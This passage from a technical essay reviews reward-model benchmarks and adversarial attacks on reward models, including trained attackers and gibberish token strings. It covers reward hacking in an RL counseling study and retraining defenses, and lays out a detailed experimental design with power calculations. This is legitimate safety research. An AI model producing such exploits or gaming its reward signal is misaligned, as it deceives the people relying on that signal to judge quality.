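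The Ties part comes closest to measuring robustness. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model with a strong arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" loses points. The overall leader scored 81.2% on Ties. Several models with lower overall averages scored higher, and the best of them reached 90.6%.

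### What the 20-point fall means

Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect that outside developers had fitted their models to the original, which they call "metric capture". Their evidence is that scores on the two benchmarks correlated strongly among reward models they trained themselves, but less strongly among models from other developers. This is what one would expect if tuning had raised some of the original scores without improving the models in general.

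This evidence is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. Malik and colleagues' own models included the ones trained on reversed labels, which may have inflated this correlation as they did the best-of-16 correlations. The outside models were mostly good, so their scores might have agreed less closely even if nobody had tuned for the original.

The new format also makes the test harder. If a reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly and its errors on the three bad answers are independent, it will score the good answer highest only $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time. The errors probably overlap, which makes the loss smaller, but several of the 20 points could come from the format alone.

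New skills account for much of the rest of the fall. Malik and colleagues designed Math, Safety and Focus as improved versions of parts of older benchmarks, and the 2024 leader averages 86% on them. It averages 66% on Factuality, Precise instructions and Ties, which test abilities the older benchmarks did not cover. The fall is therefore only weak evidence of leaks or tuning, and better evidence that a reward model can be very good at the things one benchmark measures and mediocre at others.

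Personal taste is a more extreme case. On the personalized pairs that Ma and colleagues built, the top model on RewardBench 2 scored about 69%. Gemini 3 Flash, the best general-purpose model they tested, scored below 76% in every subject area.

Researchers are starting to optimize for RewardBench 2 too. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops written guidance for language-model judges on 500 of the benchmark's prompts and tests the judges on the other 1,263. This split prevents direct leaks, but Malik and colleagues built both sets in the same way, so guidance that exploits a quirk in one will also work on the other. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites earlier work that questions whether accuracy on any narrow, fixed dataset predicts how well a reward model generalizes.

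### What this means for reWordBench and best-of-64

Like reWordBench, both RM-Bench and M-RewardBench draw on RewardBench's prompts, as Malik and colleagues point out. If a robust reward model does well on all three, that is weaker evidence that its gains carry over than if it did well on three independent benchmarks.

Leaks probably explain little of the regularized model's advantage, though. The regularized and standard models learned from the same data, HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from conversations that users shared online, so any overlap with RewardBench would have helped both.

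The size of the average drop in accuracy, and of the improvement from the penalty, depends partly on how the original RewardBench pairs were assembled. Swap Format, for example, lowers accuracy only because of the mismatched math formats in RewardBench, so a benchmark without that flaw would have no such drop for the penalty to reduce.

In the head-to-head experiment, half of the best-of-64 prompts came from RewardBench. Leaked labels could hardly have helped on those prompts, because both reward models scored new answers from the base policy. But the experiment included no prompts that real users wrote later, so it doesn't show whether the 59% win rate would hold on the questions people ask now. GPT-4's comparison of Crome with the standard model has the same limitation, because it also used RewardBench prompts.

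### Attacks that learn from the scores

Wu and colleagues wrote their transformations by hand and applied the same ones to every reward model. They expected that transformations learned for a particular model would degrade its performance more, and later studies support this.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad answers that get high scores. Let $r_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $r_2$ the score from another reward model. The attacker's own reward during reinforcement learning is

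$$\begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt, and $C$ is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. The attacker must therefore first score above $T$. After that, it gains most by writing text that the second reward model scores very low, because $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Large disagreement between the two models suggests that the answer is strange and probably bad.

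The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four human annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people thought worse. For comparison, the table includes TextFooler, an older attack that tries many synonym substitutions and keeps the best ones.

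| Reward model | Synonyms | Trained attacker | Weakness the attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | Answers without punctuation |

Each model had its own weakness, and answers that exploited it rarely worked on the other models. Even a long, fixed list of transformations is therefore likely to miss a given model's worst weakness.

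Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, went further and let the attacker use text that isn't natural language. A language model writes text as a sequence of numbers, each standing for a token. The researchers replaced each number with another using a fixed random table, which turned the attacker's sentences into nonsense, and rewarded the attacker when the nonsense scored well.

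The attack targeted the overall leader on RewardBench 2, which gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and the attacker's gibberish 43.8. All 800 gibberish answers outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5, so the model does not score all nonsense highly, and the search had to find the particular strings that work. In a variant of the attack, the gibberish scored about 7 when cut off at 1,792 tokens and over 30 at 2,048. Almost no test with fixed transformations would have found this jump. Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not test a defense.

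### Retraining on the answers that fooled the model

Bukharin and colleagues tried to repair their reward models. They paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labeled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they trained a new attacker against it and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

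Language models were trained against the repaired reward models to see whether the repair also improved outputs. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the best quality reached during training was only slightly higher than with a standard reward model. The main benefit was that quality did not collapse afterwards. With real preference data and language-model judges, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. RRM, one of the methods compared with Crome, also did well, though its training was less stable.

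The repair largely preserved ordinary accuracy. The RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain on Chat Hard and a small loss on Chat. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each model to keep, so the increase is only weak evidence of improvement. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the language models worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The whole procedure took three times as much computing as the usual one.

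The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that this attacker could no longer succeed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one attack protects against others in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They chose 100 RewardBench 2 prompts for which all their reward models ranked the answers correctly, then edited the bad answers for up to 512 steps, stopping when one outscored the good answer. At each step, the attack scored 256 edited versions and continued from the best 16.

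They chose the edits in three ways. The simplest made random typos and word changes, another used the reward model's gradients to pick replacement tokens, and the last asked a language model for words that fit the context. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted how often this raised its score. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and, in parentheses, the average number of steps, with failures counted as 512 steps. The last column shows average accuracy on ordinary preference data.

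| Training | Typos and word changes | Gradient-guided tokens | Plausible words | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| Paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) | 2.2% | 62.7% |
| Typos and word changes | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.8% | 63.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
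| Combined | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Combined training was the best defense overall. It left out paraphrases because they had helped so little. Even so, attacks using plausible word changes still succeeded 97% of the time. No method lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 0.6 points.

Language models trained against the combined reward models did slightly better than those trained against the standard reward model when Gemini 3 Flash compared their answers, seeing each pair in both orders. They won about 46% of the comparisons and lost 39% to 43%, a win rate of 52% to 53% with ties counted as half a win. The strongest version of combined training produced a reward model that fit held-out preference pairs worse than the standard one did, yet the language model trained against it still won. This supports the idea that robustness matters beyond accuracy.

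### New exploits after a repair

The least encouraging result comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to reply to patients in mental health conversations, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The language model's reward kept rising, but its score on a separate counseling benchmark rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. It had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly. For example, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start of training.

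Baldo and colleagues used a list of 20 such habits from an earlier run to build about 15,000 preference pairs in which the worse reply had at least one of them. They added these to the original 30,000 pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new language model trained against it showed the same rise and fall as before, mostly because of different habits.

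These findings can be reconciled with those of Bukharin and colleagues, who also delayed the decline with their repaired model but did not show that it would never come. Bukharin and colleagues repeated the repair, while Baldo and colleagues did it only once. The choice of good examples may matter too, because Baldo and colleagues chose as the better reply one that the original reward model had scored in its top quarter, which might have reinforced any biases not on the list.

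### How far paraphrase training transfers

Wu and colleagues' method did generalize in the ranking tests. Training on paraphrases alone also reduced the average drop on all the other transformations, for example from 17.1 to 8.9 points in Chat Hard. Both the transformations and the RewardBench prompts were new to the model, so this is real transfer, though the training did not improve accuracy on reworded safety pairs.

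But this is transfer from one set of fixed changes to another. The changes were the same for every model and did not depend on the model's scores. Tamber and colleagues tested a similar paraphrase penalty against search-based attacks. The attacks succeeded almost as often as they did against the standard model (see table), but they took 26% to 31% more steps. If each edit raises the score by a similar amount, each one gained about a fifth to a quarter less. Being somewhat less sensitive to wording may be enough for a reward model to pass a test with one random rewording, but it only slows an attacker, who will still succeed with enough tries.

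The two studies are not directly comparable. Tamber and colleagues used preference pairs instead of ratings, a different language model and different paraphrases, and they chose the penalty strength based on loss on held-out data. Wu and colleagues used a heavy penalty that lowered accuracy by several points. A heavier penalty might make a reward model more resistant to a search, although Tamber and colleagues found no clear trend as they increased theirs.

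### Best-of-n as a weak attacker

Best-of-n also searches for high scores, but it is a much weaker search than these attacks. Against the standard reward model, the typo attack scored about 25,000 texts per answer, and each step built on the best texts so far. Best-of-64 scores 64 texts, which the base policy generates independently without using the scores.

We can therefore infer little about best-of-n from the gibberish result, because best-of-n returns any given answer at most n times as often as the base policy writes it. If the base policy writes such gibberish once in a billion answers, fixing the weakness would barely change the selected outputs.

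Bukharin and colleagues found a related pattern in the correlation between the gold score and the disagreement between two reward models. For answers from their attacker, the correlation was −0.70, so more disagreement went with lower quality, but for ordinary answers it was only −0.05. The disagreement they used to find and repair errors is therefore almost no help in identifying the worst answer in an ordinary candidate pool.

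The habits that Baldo and colleagues found, by contrast, occur in ordinary text. Replies from the fully trained language model showed more than four of the habits on average, almost three times as many as at the start of training, so the starting model's replies already averaged more than one. A pool of 64 such replies would give best-of-n many of these habits to favor, and training a reward model to stop rewarding them could change many picks. Baldo and colleagues used their retrained reward model only for reinforcement learning, so whether it would pick better replies from a pool is still unknown.

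## Designing a test that could settle the question

None of the experiments described so far measured all three of robustness, which candidates the reward model picks, and output quality on the same reward models, with enough training runs to rule out luck. One study could do this, but it would need seven kinds of reward model, one shared set of candidate pools, and prompts that nobody has used for training.

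### Seven kinds of reward model

All seven reward models would start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same rated answers. Each would predict a single overall rating, because if it predicted several, a penalty could change how they combine into a score.

| Reward model | What it learns from | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ratings only | Baseline for the others |
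| Data augmentation | Ratings, plus a paraphrase of each answer with the same rating | Whether extra text alone explains a gain |
| Regularized, with $\alpha$ = 1, 3, 10 and 30 | Ratings, plus a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently | Whether the gain grows with the penalty |
| Matched standard | Ratings only, from fewer examples | Whether robustness helps beyond accuracy |

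A penalty as strong as $\alpha = 30$ can make the reward model give similar scores to answers that differ in quality, so a drop in the win rate at that setting would not be evidence against the claim.

The study needs the matched model because Wu and colleagues' penalty also lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs. Researchers would train a standard model on fewer examples until its accuracy on such pairs fell to the level of the $\alpha = 10$ model. If the penalty turned out to raise accuracy, they would give the matched model more data instead. They should do the matching in pilot runs, on preference pairs used for nothing else in the study. An accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 2,000 pairs and half a point with 8,000, so a close match needs thousands of pairs.

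Two reward models can be equally accurate on benchmark pairs but differ on the candidates sampled for best-of-n. The reward model error in Sriraman and Block's theorem concerns the base policy's own answers, so researchers should measure accuracy on those answers too. For questions with an answer key, they can count how often each reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one.

Each kind of reward model would be trained from 12 random seeds, for 84 training runs. The seed sets the starting values of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, is a good example of how to handle seeds. Its plan file fixed the tasks, the training budget and the rule for choosing 30 seeds before any run started. Both network designs then used the same 30 seeds, so every comparison was paired.

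### The same candidates for every reward model

The base policy would write 256 answers to each prompt, and all 84 reward models would score the same answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used this design on a smaller scale. A language model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and every method reused those answers in all 50 of its training runs. Two outside reward models scored each answer once. The base policy should not be too strong, because Malik and colleagues found that the choice of reward model hardly matters when most answers are correct.

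The study would compare the outputs each reward model picks at n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. At n = 1 there is no selection, so this is the baseline for all the reward models. In theory, less noise in the scores helps more in larger pools. Testing a wide range of n would check this and show whether quality peaks and then falls, as it did in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

The 256 answers are enough for all the smaller pools. When a program can check every answer, researchers don't even have to draw the smaller pools. Suppose the reward model ranks the 256 candidates without ties. The candidate in place $r$ is the best of a random pool of n with probability

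$$\binom{256-r}{n-1}\Big/\binom{256}{n}$$

For n = 64, the top candidate has a 25% chance of being picked, the second 19% and the third 14%. Adding up these probabilities over the correct candidates gives the expected accuracy of best-of-64 across every possible pool, so the result doesn't depend on which pool was drawn. Human raters and language-model judges are too expensive to use on every candidate, so they would judge only the picks from one pool of each size.

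### Prompts

The study would use four groups of prompts:

- 4,000 new requests from real users, collected after the training data and the base policy were finished
- 2,000 questions with checkable answers, in math, code and factual knowledge
- 1,000 safety prompts, half of them harmful requests that a model should decline and half harmless requests that look similar
- 500 adversarial prompts, such as questions with a false premise, instructions hidden in quoted text, and requests where a long, polished answer is worse than a short one

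Researchers would fix all the prompts before training any reward model and would not use them to choose $\alpha$ or decide when to stop training.

If the prompt writers keep only adversarial prompts that fool a standard reward model, the standard model will lose because of how the prompts were selected. It would be fairer to write the prompts without testing them on any reward model, or to test them on several public models unrelated to the study.

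The test needs many checkable questions. *AIME 2024*, a set of competition problems, has only 30, so a single extra correct answer moves the score by about 3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the scores of nine models on such tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. If a test has 2,000 questions, and exactly one of two reward models picks a correct answer on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{0.15/2000}$, or about 0.9 points. The study could then reliably detect a gain of about 2.4 points.

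That calculation compares the two reward models question by question. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because models tend to do poorly on the same questions. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores by question halves the variance of the difference.

### Scoring the picks

Programs would grade the answers that can be checked automatically. For the rest, people and language models would compare the answers chosen by two reward models, without knowing which reward model chose which answer.

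Human raters would focus on the main comparison between the standard reward model and the regularized one with $\alpha = 10$, at n = 64. For each of the 12 pairs of runs, they would compare the responses to 100 prompts on which the two models picked differently, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. Raters could call a tie, and if they did so a third of the time, 800 untied comparisons would remain.

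At least three language-model judges from different developers would compare many more picks. None of them should have written the paraphrases, rated the training data or produced the candidates. In support of this rule, Eisenstein and colleagues found that PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, detected more reward hacking in the results of reinforcement learning than a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models. They also showed PaLM 2 each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority, which removes most of the effect of position.

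The human ratings would also provide a check on the judges, but only if both rate the same kind of pairs. The judge that Ma and colleagues used agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of their benchmark pairs. In those pairs, human raters gave the better answers an average of about 4.9 out of 5 on the user's personal criteria and the worse answers about 1.5. Two picks from one candidate pool will usually be much closer in quality, so agreement would probably be lower.

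### How often rewording changes the pick

The link between robustness and the choice of candidate needs its own measurement. For each prompt, researchers would paraphrase every candidate $y_i$ into $\tilde{y}_i$, then check whether the reward model still picks the same candidate. The pick-change rate over $N$ prompts is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_i r(x,y_i) \neq \arg\max_i r(x,\tilde{y}_i)\right]$$

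where $\arg\max_i$ means the candidate with the highest score. Identical candidates count as one, and the reward model's ties are broken at random. Without that rule, a reward model that gave every answer the same score could always return the first candidate and appear perfectly stable.

The study should report the pick-change rate under paraphrase next to a baseline, the rate at which two standard models with different seeds disagree. This baseline can be high even when the models are almost equally accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for summarizing Reddit posts, using five separately pretrained networks and five training seeds for each. Their largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet at n = 64, two of these models picked different summaries on 57% of prompts when they were built on the same pretrained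 network, and on 74% when they were built on separately pretrained networks.

The paraphrases also need checking, because some will change the meaning, and a good reward model should sometimes change its pick when that happens. To reduce the problem, the test would generate the paraphrases with a different language model from the one that paraphrased the training data, and programs would confirm that paraphrasing had not changed the final answer to any checkable question.

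The next step is to test whether reward models with lower pick-change rates pick better answers. Each of the 84 reward models has a pick-change rate, an accuracy and a gain in quality of its picks over a single random answer. The partial correlation described in the section on comparisons across many reward models estimates how the pick-change rate relates to the gain at equal accuracy. With 84 independent models, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of magnitude 0.3. The most convincing version of this analysis compares only seeds of the same kind of reward model. If the more stable of the 12 standard models also picked better answers, the penalty could not be the reason.

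### How many comparisons

Researchers rarely calculate sample sizes in advance for this kind of work. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed papers with human evaluations from a 2019 language-processing conference and found only one that had done so.

Suppose the true win rate among untied comparisons is $p$. The number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is

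$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. N is about 780 for a win rate of 55%. It rises to about 2,200 for 53% and 4,900 for 52%, because halving the win rate's distance from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

Ties increase the number of prompts the test needs. The next table uses the rates at which two reward models built on the same pretrained network disagreed in the Reddit study. The two kinds of reward model in the new study might disagree more or less often.

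| n | Prompts with different picks | Prompts to detect 55% | Prompts to detect 53% | Prompts to detect 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 3,000 | 8,500 | 19,100 |
| 16 | 43% | 1,800 | 5,000 | 11,300 |
| 64 | 57% | 1,400 | 3,800 | 8,600 |

With 4,000 new requests, the study could detect a 53% win rate at n = 64. At n = 4, where the expected gain is smaller, it could detect 55% but not 53%. A 55% win rate among untied picks at n = 64 would fall to 52.8% if ties counted as half a win, so the study should report both figures.

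Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models and ran all six pairwise tests at the 5% level. At least one test came out significant 19% of the time, and a standard correction reduced this to about 4%. The seven kinds of reward model allow 21 pairwise tests at each n. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, $\alpha = 10$ against the standard model on new requests at n = 64, and apply a correction to the others. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies such corrections and calculates how many test items a comparison needs.

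### Why training runs count too

Comparing one standard model with one regularized model can't rule out a lucky training run, no matter how many prompts the comparison uses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds".

In the new study, each pair of runs with the same seed gives one win rate. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true win rate from one pair of runs to another, $N$ the number of untied comparisons per pair, and $\Delta$ the distance from 50% that the study should detect. The number of pairs needed is roughly

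$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{0.25}{N}\right)+2$$

The extra 2 allows for having to estimate the spread from only a few runs. With N = 2,000, the formula gives these numbers:

| Spread between pairs of runs ($\sigma$) | Pairs to detect 55% | Pairs to detect 53% | Pairs to detect 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 points | 6 | 11 | 23 |
| 4 points | 8 | 18 | 36 |

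If $\sigma$ is 3 points, 12 seeds are just enough to detect a 53% win rate. Judging ten times as many prompts would reduce the number of pairs needed only from 11 to 10. The researchers should estimate $\sigma$ in a pilot and adjust the number of seeds accordingly. Other experiments can need many more seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a measured standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. At that level, a comparison of two training recipes needs 16 seeds per recipe to detect a 5-point gain and about 99 to detect a 2-point gain.

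Twelve pairs are also enough for a permutation test like the one Zang and colleagues ran on changes in confidence. With so few pairs, researchers can try every combination of signs instead of a random sample. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, so the test could not reach the 5% level however large the gain. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 3.1%.

More seeds don't make up for having too few prompts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated 36 coding tasks 13 times each. If repeated results for a task have a correlation of $\rho$, the 13 results give only as much information as $13/(1+12\rho)$ independent ones. The divisor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so in the worst case 13 repetitions gave hardly more information than one. In the new study, the regularized model will do better on some prompts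 whatever the seed, and only more prompts can average this out.

A negative result needs enough runs as well, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes a test for this problem. Researchers choose a margin too small to matter and conclude that two methods are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. In one of Knopov and Shvai's earlier experiments, two methods differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin was 0.01. With two training runs per method, the chance of establishing equivalence was about 3%. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

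By the same reasoning, 12 pairs of reward models could be enough to show that the win rate is between 47% and 53%, if $\sigma$ is 3 points and the penalty has no real effect. Narrowing that range to between 48% and 52% would take about 24 pairs.

### What each result would mean

The researchers should write down how they will interpret each result before they see any data.

| Result | Interpretation |
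|---|---|
| The win rate rises with $\alpha$, people and all judges agree, and the gain holds against the matched model | Strong evidence that robustness improves the selected outputs |
| The win rate does not rise with $\alpha$ at any strength | Evidence against the claim; one good result at $\alpha = 10$ was probably luck |
| Data augmentation does as well as the penalty | Training on paraphrases helps, but the penalty is unnecessary |
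| The regularized model beats the standard model but not the matched one | The gain comes from accuracy or from a side effect of the matching, and robustness has no demonstrated benefit |
| The regularized model beats the matched model but not the standard one | Robustness helps at equal accuracy, but the penalty costs as much as it gains |
| The gain appears with only one judge, and people don't share its preference | The reward model's picks suit that judge's taste |
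| Picks change less under paraphrase, but quality doesn't improve | The penalty works as intended, but sensitivity to wording was not costing much quality |
| Quality improves, but picks change as often as before | Something other than robustness to wording explains the gain |
| Ordinary requests improve, but more harmful answers get through | The outputs are more helpful, but nobody should call them better aligned |
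| The whole confidence interval lies within the chosen margin around 50% | Any benefit is too small to matter for this base policy and range of prompts |

Several of these results could occur together. Even if the gain grows with n, the comparison with the matched model is still needed, because higher accuracy also makes the gain grow with n.

### Costs and cheaper versions

The full study is large but feasible for a well-funded group. The 7,500 prompts need 1.9 million candidates, and 84 reward models would produce about 160 million scores. If an answer averages 500 tokens, that is 80 billion tokens of text to score. With three judges and both answer orders, judging all six comparisons with the standard model at n = 64 would take about a million calls. If three people rate each of the 1,200 human comparisons for five minutes each, the rating would take 300 hours in total.

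The simplest useful version requires no training. Researchers could take an existing reward model, paraphrase each candidate three times, average the scores of the four wordings, and return the original candidate with the highest average. If the noise from wording is independent across the four versions, averaging halves its standard deviation, which in the earlier normal-distribution example raises the expected quality of best-of-64 from 1.66 to 2.10. If the averaged scores don't pick better answers than the single scores, sensitivity to wording is probably not the main problem. Because the reward model stays the same, this test isolates the effect of wording better than any comparison between two training methods, but it can't show whether the penalty works.

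A second option is to keep the pretrained network fixed and train only the final layer, which produces the score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* did this, which made 50 runs per method practical. A paraphrase penalty could then change only how the score weighs features the network already computes, so a failure would not rule out a benefit from training the full network. Researchers could also build reward models on the 15 pretrained networks that Eisenstein and colleagues released, to measure how much results vary with the pretrained network as well as with the training seed.

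With a budget for about 18 training runs, the best choice is probably to train the standard, data-augmentation and $\alpha = 10$ models with six seeds each, then compare them at n = 64 on the checkable questions and with one outside judge. If $\sigma$ is 3 points, six pairs can detect a 55% win rate but not 53%. This test would show whether the 59% result holds with new seeds and whether the penalty adds anything to the paraphrases. Without the matched model and the other penalty strengths, it could not show that robustness caused a gain.
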